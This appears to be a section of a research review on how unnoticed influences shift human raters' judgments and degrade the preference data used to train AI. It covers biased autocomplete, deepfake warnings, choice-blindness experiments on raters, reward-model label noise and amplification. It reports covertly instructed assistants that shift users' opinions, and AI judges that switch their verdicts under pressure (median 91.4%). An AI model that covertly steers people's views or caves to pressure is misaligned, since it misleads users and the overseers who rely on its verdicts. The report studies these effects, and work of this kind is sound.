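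The researchers asked for ratings of importance, interest and sentiment as well as truth, to see whether repetition affected truth ratings in particular or raised ratings in general. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated claims than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
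| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose the most. They interpret Qwen's results as a general response to familiarity. The distinction matters less for oversight, because either could lead an AI rater to favour an answer that contains a repeated claim. A developer would have to test the model it planned to use, and these four small models are a poor guide to the much stronger ones available in late 2026.

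One advantage of AI raters is that developers can test them in ways that are impossible with people. In this experiment, the models gave almost identical ratings when the researchers repeated a run. A developer could therefore give a model the same comparison with and without the repeated posts and see whether its choice changed. The developer could also start each comparison in a new conversation so that earlier text had no effect.

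Starting a fresh conversation would not remove the influence of claims repeated in the model's training data. If a false claim appears on thousands of pages, it may be familiar to a human rater and common in an AI rater's training data. The two could then agree on the wrong answer, and a developer who used one to check the other would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

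## Do people notice when AI changes their views, and do warnings help?

Many email programs and word processors suggest the next few words as a person types. If the suggestions favour one side of an argument, the writer may end up agreeing with that side. Researchers have measured how far writers' opinions shift and compared this with the writers' own accounts of the shift. An overseer who uses an AI assistant to write down the reasons for her verdicts could be influenced in the same way.

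### Autocomplete that takes a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction.

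Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the assistant and took only 11.5% entirely from it, which suggests they weren't accepting suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant had the largest effect on the posts of people who finished quickly, but its effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments with 2,582 people and published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided, another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete. The final survey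 mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

On a five-point scale, people who received the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the content of the arguments probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from their own words, or have one side's arguments freshest in mind. The researchers did not design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

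In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People given biased AI suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not.

People who rejected the suggestions may still have been influenced by them. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. But Williams-Ceci herself said that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the researchers counted them in the average.

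These effects are much larger than the one Velez and colleagues found after a chatbot covertly argued a position for eight weeks. That chatbot raised its topic only occasionally, whereas the autocomplete suggestions stayed on topic and appeared while people were working out what to say. The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects, so they do not show whether a rater would still hold the AI's opinion a month later.

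### What the writers noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked everyone who had used the assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and whether it had "inspired or changed" their "thinking and argument".

| | Assistant shared the writer's opinion | Assistant opposed the writer's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not reasonable and balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking | 34% | about 20% |

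Even among writers whose opinion the assistant opposed, more than half called its suggestions balanced. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three quarters of the people with AI support also called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

People seem to notice bias mainly when it goes against them. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a small study of people writing film reviews, found that writers whose opinion closely matched the assistant's slant did not realise it was slanted. One of them had assumed the suggestions were mostly negative because the system knew the film was bad.

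The two columns of the table also depend on memory. Jakesch and colleagues worried that asking for people's opinions before the task would commit them to an answer, so they asked afterwards what those opinions had been. The groups' answers differed by 0.14 standard deviations, although random assignment should have made their real earlier opinions nearly the same. The assistant apparently changed some people's memories of what they used to think, as a persuasive classmate did in the busing study.

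### What a denial shows

The figures don't establish that most of these writers were wrong about whether the assistant had influenced them. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who approved of social media by 10 percentage points. If it moved nobody in the opposite direction, it may have changed as few as 10 answers in 100. Between 20% and 34% of writers said that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking, and that group could include everyone whose answer changed.

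The same is true of the later experiments. If an average shift of half a point comes from a fraction p of the writers, each of whom moves k points, then

p = 0.5 / k

The average would be the same whether half of the writers moved one point or a quarter moved two points. In the second case, the other three quarters could truthfully deny any influence. More likely, many people moved a little, but the average can't confirm this.

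A better test would compare the people who denied influence with the control group. If the deniers had moved towards the AI's position and the control group had not, at least some of the denials would be wrong. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who deny influence may differ from others in ways that affect their opinions, such as how much they already knew about the topic.

If many of the denials are wrong, one explanation is that people know they changed their minds but don't like to admit that a writing tool was responsible. This would fit the table, since it is probably more embarrassing to admit being swayed by an assistant that disagreed with you than being helped by one that agreed. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions, so they had more influence on their writing to report. Researchers could test for reluctance by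 paying people for accurate answers, or by asking how much the assistant had influenced other participants.

Another explanation is that people thought the arguments were good, so they might reasonably have credited the arguments rather than the assistant for changing their minds. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had already selected the ideas they chose from, so they could judge each one fairly and still get a one-sided picture.

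Suppose answers A and B have five flaws each, and a rater working alone would find two in each. An AI assistant points out three more flaws, all in B. She confirms that all three are correct and adds them to her notes, which now list two flaws for A and five for B, so she prefers A. She would honestly say that she had made up her own mind. A warning about bias would not tell her what the assistant had left out, but she could restore the tie by asking the assistant for three more flaws in A.

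The remaining explanation is that people did not notice the shift. The list's weaker effect partly supports this, because people persuaded only by good arguments should also have been persuaded by the same arguments in a list. But they may have read the list less carefully than suggestions that appeared in the middle of their own sentences. Jakesch and colleagues also found that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This suggests that argument was not the whole cause, because a series of convincing arguments should have moved writers gradually.

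The experiments do not show how common each explanation is. A developer could make raters' reports anonymous to reduce reluctance, and could show the opposing case to raters who trust one-sided arguments. Neither step would make reports more accurate if raters don't notice the influence. In all of these cases, a rater's denial is weak evidence that an assistant had no effect on her.

### When the chatbot changes more than the person

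Longer conversations give people more opportunity to notice an AI's influence. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues studied 266 people who each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement against their view. The others debated a chatbot for at least ten minutes. The chatbot began on the opposite side and, for about half of these people, also had personal information about them.

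People's answers moved by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale after the fixed statement, 0.87 after an ordinary debate and 0.93 after a personalised one. The differences between these three conditions were not statistically significant. In ordinary debates, the chatbot's answers moved more than people's did, by 1.19 points, and the average gap between the two sides fell from 3.5 points to 1.7.

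Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. After an adjustment for the other group's results, the measured gap in ordinary debates closed by about 1.8 points, or 44% of the scale's 4-point range. The perceived gap closed by about 2.3 points, or 29% of its scale's 8-point range. The comparison is rough because the two measures used different questions.

Jiang and colleagues warn that people may underestimate AI's influence on their own views. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because people's views hardly changed and most of the change they missed was in the chatbot's position. Missing that change could still mislead an overseer. If a chatbot gives in after a rater defends her verdict, she may mistake its agreement for independent support.

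People can see influence more easily if they have first committed to an answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. A person in this position knows that she changed her answer and what she saw just before. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

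### Warnings about a biased assistant

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the AI's suggestions if they knew they were biased. In their second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in opinion.

This result is hard to explain if people shifted only because they didn't know the assistant was biased. People who know about the bias may still not know how far it has moved their own opinions, which they would need to know to correct for it. They might also find a particular suggestion convincing and decide that it was fair despite the warning. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion while people were writing.

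People may also accept a distortion they know about. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested this with 669 writers who could edit an AI-written paragraph about their political opinion and then choose between it and their own version. Some had to acknowledge a disclaimer before each step, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a disclaimer, 23.1% edited the AI paragraph and 57.8% preferred AI writing to their own. The disclaimers did not reliably change either figure. Some writers may have been willing to accept a less accurate account of their views in exchange for clearer prose.

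A favourable attitude to AI can have a similar effect on people who check its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions for an annotation task. The suggestions were labelled as coming from an AI system, but people who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct the wrong ones. The label may have given these people a reason to trust the suggestions.

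### Confessions that never happened

Deepfakes test more clearly whether knowing the source removes an influence, because a good argument is still good if AI wrote it, while a video of a confession is worthless as evidence if the person never confessed. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, on whether viewers would ignore such a video after a warning.

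In the first two experiments, participants watched John Carter, a fictional local official, appear to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

In the first experiment, people who had read that the video was a deepfake still gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The second experiment added a general warning that deepfakes exist and a real version of the video with another actor. It also included groups that saw no warning.

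| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group in this experiment averaged −0.29, so the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the effect. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so this percentage is imprecise.

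The third experiment used a different kind of story and a video that AI had generated from scratch. In it, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, appeared to confess to eating meat. Among those who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of people given no warning concluded from it that the story was true, compared with 56.0% of those given a specific warning.

The warnings also made people doubt real evidence. In the second experiment, the general warning lowered the rating for the real video by 0.69 points, although it did not make people more likely to think either video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings for this reason. Similarly, an overseer may discount a colleague's sound report if a detector wrongly flags it as AI-generated.

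### Did viewers really believe the warning?

Some participants may have ignored the video's label because they didn't trust it. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at people who saw a warning and then said the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, the average guilt rating among these 52 people was also 0.87, and 53.8% of them used the video's content to explain why they thought Carter was guilty. In the second experiment, 44.7% of 47 such people did the same, as did 50.0% of 30 in the third.

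But these people may not have been certain that the video was fake. The group seems to have included anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" when asked. A person who still thinks the video might be real has some reason to let it affect her judgment. If she thinks there is a probability q that it is real, and averages the ratings for a real confession and for no confession accordingly, her rating will be

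2.18q − 0.29(1 − q)

The average rating of 0.62 after a specific warning corresponds to a q of about 0.37. For the 47 people in the second experiment who said the video was a deepfake, the average was 0.43, or a q of about 0.29. Someone who answers "maybe yes" could easily have that much doubt. People may not combine probabilities this way, but the calculation shows incomplete belief in the warning could explain much of the remaining influence.

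Clark and Lewandowsky also suggest that some participants, who were judging a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, may have answered as they would about a character in a film. A viewer can call a character a murderer while knowing that an actor is playing him. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but the researchers could not rule it out.

Participants also relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who said the video was fake, 61.5% cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 42.3% mentioned the warning. A more convincing deepfake would have fewer defects, so people might be more likely to doubt a warning that it is fake.

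### The missing explanation

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content was "likely to be false" made people less inclined to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had not seen the video.

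In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the fraud introduction together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect, compared with a group that got no warning and heard the doctor introduction. The warning made more difference when people thought the witness was a doctor, perhaps because those who heard about the fraud convictions already had a reason to doubt the witness.

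Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation kept its influence because nothing replaced it. Psychologists call this lasting influence after a correction the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people want a complete account of an event. The deepfake named a driver, and removing that name left the accident unexplained. Corrections often do remove the effect of false claims about someone's character, perhaps because rejecting those claims doesn't leave an event unexplained.

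An engineer could have the same difficulty with an AI agent's report on a software failure. Suppose the report blames a faulty database connection, and a colleague then tells her that the agent made this up. If she has no other explanation, she may keep suspecting the database connection. She would drop the idea more easily if her colleague could show her what had gone wrong.

### Reputations and beliefs

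An influence can also survive because a correction changes what people believe but not how they feel. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Hameleers and colleagues of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In 2021, the researchers showed some participants a deepfake of a politician. The American video had Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one had Sybrand Buma, a moderate, attacking immigration.

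Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians fell anyway. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage disappeared within a week, with or without a correction. The videos did not change people's wider political views, such as Americans' opinions of the riot.

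This pattern matters for raters because a preference can depend on an overall impression. Suppose a rater sees a fabricated screenshot of a chatbot insulting a user, then learns it is fake. She may no longer believe the insult happened but still find that chatbot's answers a little colder. Asking whether she believed the screenshot would not reveal the effect. The Dutch and American results suggest that waiting a few days before she rates the chatbot might help more than a correction.

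A thorough explanation can sometimes remove the effects of a deepfake. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes led people to remember political scandals that never happened and in some cases reduced their stated intention to vote for a candidate by up to 20%. After the researchers explained the deception, a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. Some of this recovery might have happened without the explanation, as it did for Pelosi and Buma.

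### When labels and warnings do reduce influence

Labels have a clearer effect on belief than on behaviour. Clark and Lewandowsky cite *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), which found that AI labels made people believe online content less but had little effect on how likely they said they were to engage with it. They also cite a 2024 study in which telling people that advice came from AI did not change how far they followed it, even when the advice encouraged dishonesty.

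Telling people only who made something may not give them a reason to reject it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, nearly everyone who saw the label believed it, but the messages were just as persuasive. This may be reasonable, because the strength of an argument for a policy doesn't depend on its author. A label on a supposed recording should matter much more, because a fake recording provides no evidence of the event. The deepfake warnings removed much, but not all, of the effect.

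Information about an AI's motives can make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people who held a misconception about economics discussed it with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the view that academic economists share. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

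This seems to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, in which a warning about bias made no difference. The results may differ because the influence takes different forms. When a chatbot argues openly, people can argue back, and if they recognize its political bias, they know which way to correct for it. An autocomplete suggestion appears inside the writer's own sentence, where it may seem more like help with wording than an attempt to persuade. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same warning in both settings.

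The economics experiment also shows that less influence does not always mean better judgment. The chatbot argued for the expert view, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep their misconception. A developer who tells raters to distrust AI could make them reject accurate corrections as well as false claims.

Warnings may be most useful when people also receive a specific correction. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read a misleading AI-written article. A general warning that AI makes mistakes did not by itself reduce the article's effect on their reasoning, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together removed the effect. The researchers also note that neither warnings nor corrections usually eliminate the influence of misinformation,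 so this result may be unusual.

In the insomnia example, a note reading "AI wrote this article" would give the rater a reason to be careful but no way to tell whether the supplement works. If she instead read that trials found no benefit from the supplement and that regular sleeping hours do help, she could judge the two answers again.

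## What unnoticed influence does to the feedback that trains AI

A rater who doesn't notice an influence on her choice can't report it, so the choice enters the training data as an ordinary preference. The damage depends mainly on how many other raters lean the same way and how training treats mistaken choices.

### Raters who defended the answer they had rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiment to the work of AI raters. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half the comparisons, a new page showed them their chosen answer and asked why they preferred it. On four of those pages, the software instead showed the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

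Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Eleven raters made those objections, and the other 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One rater had picked an answer explaining how people came to associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page instead showed the rival answer, which simply called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

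Nine raters who never objected still described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so 20 of the 50 (40%) showed some awareness. The raters' written reasons also suggest that many had not simply adopted the wrong answer.

| What the rater's written reason matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The rater objected to the swap | 9% |
| The answer the rater had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer the rater had rejected | 21% |
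| Neither answer in particular | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, raters clearly gave reasons for an answer they had rejected. In about a third, they seem to have explained their real choice from memory, perhaps without reading the new page closely. Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, with manual checks.

The result shows that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch errors in the record, since most of them did not flag a swap made moments earlier. It does not mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because the swap came after the rater had chosen and could not have affected that choice.

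The swap misled raters about a choice they had already made, whereas synthetic content they read earlier might change the choice itself. Missing the swap therefore doesn't show that a rater would miss such an effect, or that the effect exists. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. Many professional platforms keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

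### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took training data from a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons and reversed a random share of the labels. The two reward models tested had 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while those in commercial use typically have at least 7 billion.

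On 8,552 test comparisons, Wu measured accuracy (how often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher) and margin (the average gap between the two scores). The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Accuracy barely changed at first, as these results for the smaller model show.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Comparisons on which the model's pick changed |
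|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the better of two answers, and a random share s of the labels gets reversed. The share of labels that favour the better answer is then

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.8 − 0.6s

With no reversals, 80% of labels favor the better answer, and the fitted score gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Reversing 22% of the labels lowers that share to about 67% and the gap to 0.70, about half. But the better answer still scores higher until half the labels are reversed, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

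If every margin halved, a developer could compensate by giving the reward more weight during training. But Wu also found changes in the order of the answers, which are harder to repair. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and it vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information about quality. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

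Errors on close comparisons did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the lowest margins, both reward models lost nearly all of their signal, and the smaller model's choice changed on 40% of test comparisons. Reversing the 30% with the highest margins changed its choice on only 23%. An unnoticed influence is also most likely to change a rater's choice when two answers are close in quality. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an article about a supplement would affect only some of the comparisons that involve the supplement.

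### Inconsistent ratings that lean one way

Wu made the labels wrong on purpose, while Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unreliable judgments in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where the same person had rated identical or very similar items. One PRISM rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs of similar items in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

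Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Some of those flips would have happened anyway, because removing raters at random also overturns close majorities. The scale may explain part of the link with leniency, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to differ by 15 points. Severe raters can look consistent for that reason alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

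Their method would also miss some of the influence that synthetic content might have. A rater who has read so much AI prose that she always rewards its formatting would give very consistent ratings. If a developer kept only consistent raters, she would stay in the pool and her preference would count for more.

### When averaging helps and when it doesn't

Many developers would reply that individual mistakes hardly matter, because a reward model learns from thousands of choices and the errors cancel out. This is true when raters' mistakes are unrelated and each rater is right more often than not. If 101 independent raters vote on which of two answers is better, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

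Now suppose the raters have all read the same misleading article, which lowers each one's chance of being right to 40%. The majority is right only about 2% of the time. The raters still vote separately, but the article pushes them all toward the wrong answer, so adding more raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
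|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

A fall from 60% to 40% is larger than most measured effects. The estimates for a familiar claim were closer to 5 or 10 points, which would lower each rater's accuracy from 60% to 55% or 50%. Averaging enough raters still works at 55%, where a majority of 1,001 would be right more than 99% of the time, but adding raters doesn't help at 50%.

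Reward models are more sensitive than majority votes to shifts in raters' choices, because they also learn how strong a preference is. If support for the better answer falls from 60% to 55%, the majority still chooses it, but the fitted score gap halves from 0.41 to 0.20. In their model of rater strain, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish random variation around a stable preference, which fades as labels accumulate, from a persistent push in one direction, which remains however many labels a developer collects.

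Random errors can even make a shared bias worse. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, researchers trained an image classifier to judge whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point tilt towards "sad", the classifier reproduced the tilt. When the labels were random apart from the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. The random labels contained no other pattern to learn, so the best way to predict them was to always give the more common answer.

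A reward model compares two answers instead of sorting single items, so the result may not carry over exactly, but Wu found something similar. The smaller reward model already tended slightly to score longer answers higher, and its rankings followed length more closely when half the labels were wrong (a rank correlation of 0.39).

### AI suggestions and agreement between raters

Developers often check the quality of labels by measuring how well raters agree. AI assistance can undermine this check by giving every rater the same suggestion. In the labelling experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, AI suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that won majority support. The share chosen by all five workers more than quadrupled, from 8% when workers could not see GPT-4's labels to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance.

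This would look like a more reliable group of workers to someone who saw only the final labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not solve the problem, since most still accepted more than 80% of them. Workers still seemed to be paying attention, because they failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. The texts came from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination, and one label marked speakers who said they had based their decision on data. Unassisted workers applied this label to 4 of 200 texts, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text applied it to 19.

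The workers who saw suggestions may sometimes have been right. The task was subjective, and an AI can point out a theme that a hurried person overlooks. But the workers' agreement can't show whether the AI did this, because their five opinions were no longer independent. The same problem would arise if raters comparing chatbot answers all saw the same AI-written critique.

### AI judges as replacements

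If people are so easily influenced, a developer might prefer to have AI systems do the rating. Another reason to use AI is that people will probably find it increasingly difficult to supervise systems more capable than themselves, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). Google DeepMind's plan for such systems uses AI to help with oversight.

Wu tested 15 AI judges in a version of the choice blindness experiment. Each model compared two answers, named the better one and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, going along with it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six went along with it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

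This is much better than the human raters did, but the models had an advantage because their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them state only a choice, four of the 15 accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models had only been comparing the claim with their own earlier text. Six models still caught nearly every false claim without that help, presumably by rereading the two answers.

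The judges were much worse at resisting pressure. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the 13 models that received this test in its intended form, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. This is a serious weakness if an engineer discusses a verdict with an AI judge and takes its agreement as confirmation. It matters less in automated rating, where nobody argues with the judge. The 15 models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

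AI judges have preferences too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier findings that they favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. One study it cites suggests that judges favour their own writing because they favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper's own experiments show that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. So a developer can't assume that a judge without post-training would lack this preference.

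Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), various models classified YouTube replies. The models and human annotators all agreed on the easiest fifth, but on the rest, the models agreed more with one another than with the humans. In the labelling experiment, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama also scored higher for agreement with each other (0.62 out of 1) than with unassisted workers (0.47 and 0.44). The models may have been right and the people wrong, but either way, a panel of such judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Its members may also share an error, as the 101 raters did.

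### A possible loop between AI style and human taste

The most worrying possibility is a loop in which AI prose becomes more common in what people read, raters grow used to it and start to prefer it, a reward model learns that preference, and the next AI system writes even more in that style. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link in the loop | State of the evidence |
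|---|---|
| AI style spreads through what people read and say | Good |
| Earlier exposure makes raters prefer that style | Indirect and mixed |
| Reward models learn raters' preferences about style | Good |
| Training makes the preferred style more common | Good in theory, with some support from real models |
| The new system shifts people's judgments again | One laboratory demonstration, using faces |

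Surveys of the web suggest that people almost certainly encounter a lot of AI text, and people have started to use some of its vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. After ChatGPT's release, speakers in both used "delve" more often than the earlier trend predicted. In the talks, words such as "comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also rose above their earlier trends. Some academics may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, but that is less likely to explain the spontaneous speech in podcasts.

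Raters seem to like typical text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more predictable to a raw language model. The researchers attribute this to people liking text that is familiar and easy to process. But predictable answers may also be clearer or better organised, and the researchers did not know what the raters had read before.

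Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested vocabulary more directly. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in such places. Each rater saw pairs of scientific abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same content, but one contained more of the words that Llama favours after training on human feedback. Raters preferred that version 52.4% of the time.

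Juzek and Ward report this small preference as highly significant, but their test for this treats 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20. Their other analysis allows for differences between raters, and its results imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. Juzek and Ward also leave open whether any preference comes from age, dialect or skimming unfamiliar text.

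Exposure could even turn raters against AI style. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", one of the words that Llama overuses most, raters chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out, as "delve" seems to have done in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), their earlier experiment with 201 people in India. If raters mark down text for using words they have come to associate with AI, the feedback loop would weaken, at least for the features they notice.

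Preferences also depend on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred human prose to that of an ordinary chatbot. Other college-educated readers preferred the chatbot's writing quality (an odds ratio of 1.82, where 1 would mean no preference). In Wang and colleagues' study, experts in language models divided their votes evenly between human and AI text overall, but strongly favoured AI text when they could not tell which was which. People may like AI prose unless they recognise it, or the AI texts that were hardest to recognise may have been the best written.

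Reward models readily learn stylistic preferences and can exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' biases to features of their training data and concludes that standard RLHF magnifies subtle patterns in the labels. To counter this, it added comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. This reduced average miscalibration, the mismatch between the reward models' preferences and people's, by only 6.9%.

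**Amplification.** Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how a small preference can grow during the last step of RLHF. Suppose two answers are equally good, but an influence on some raters raises overall support for answer A from 50% to 53%. The reward model then scores A about 0.12 higher. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the language model writes A instead of B by

e^(0.12 / λ)

where λ is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. If the model wrote A and B equally often before and λ is 1, it now writes A 53% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it writes A about 77% of the time. A 3-point shift among raters has become a 27-point shift in what the model writes.

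Zhang and colleagues derive a related result for a preference for typical text. If α is the strength of that preference, training raises the original probability of each equally good answer to the power

γ = 1 + α / λ
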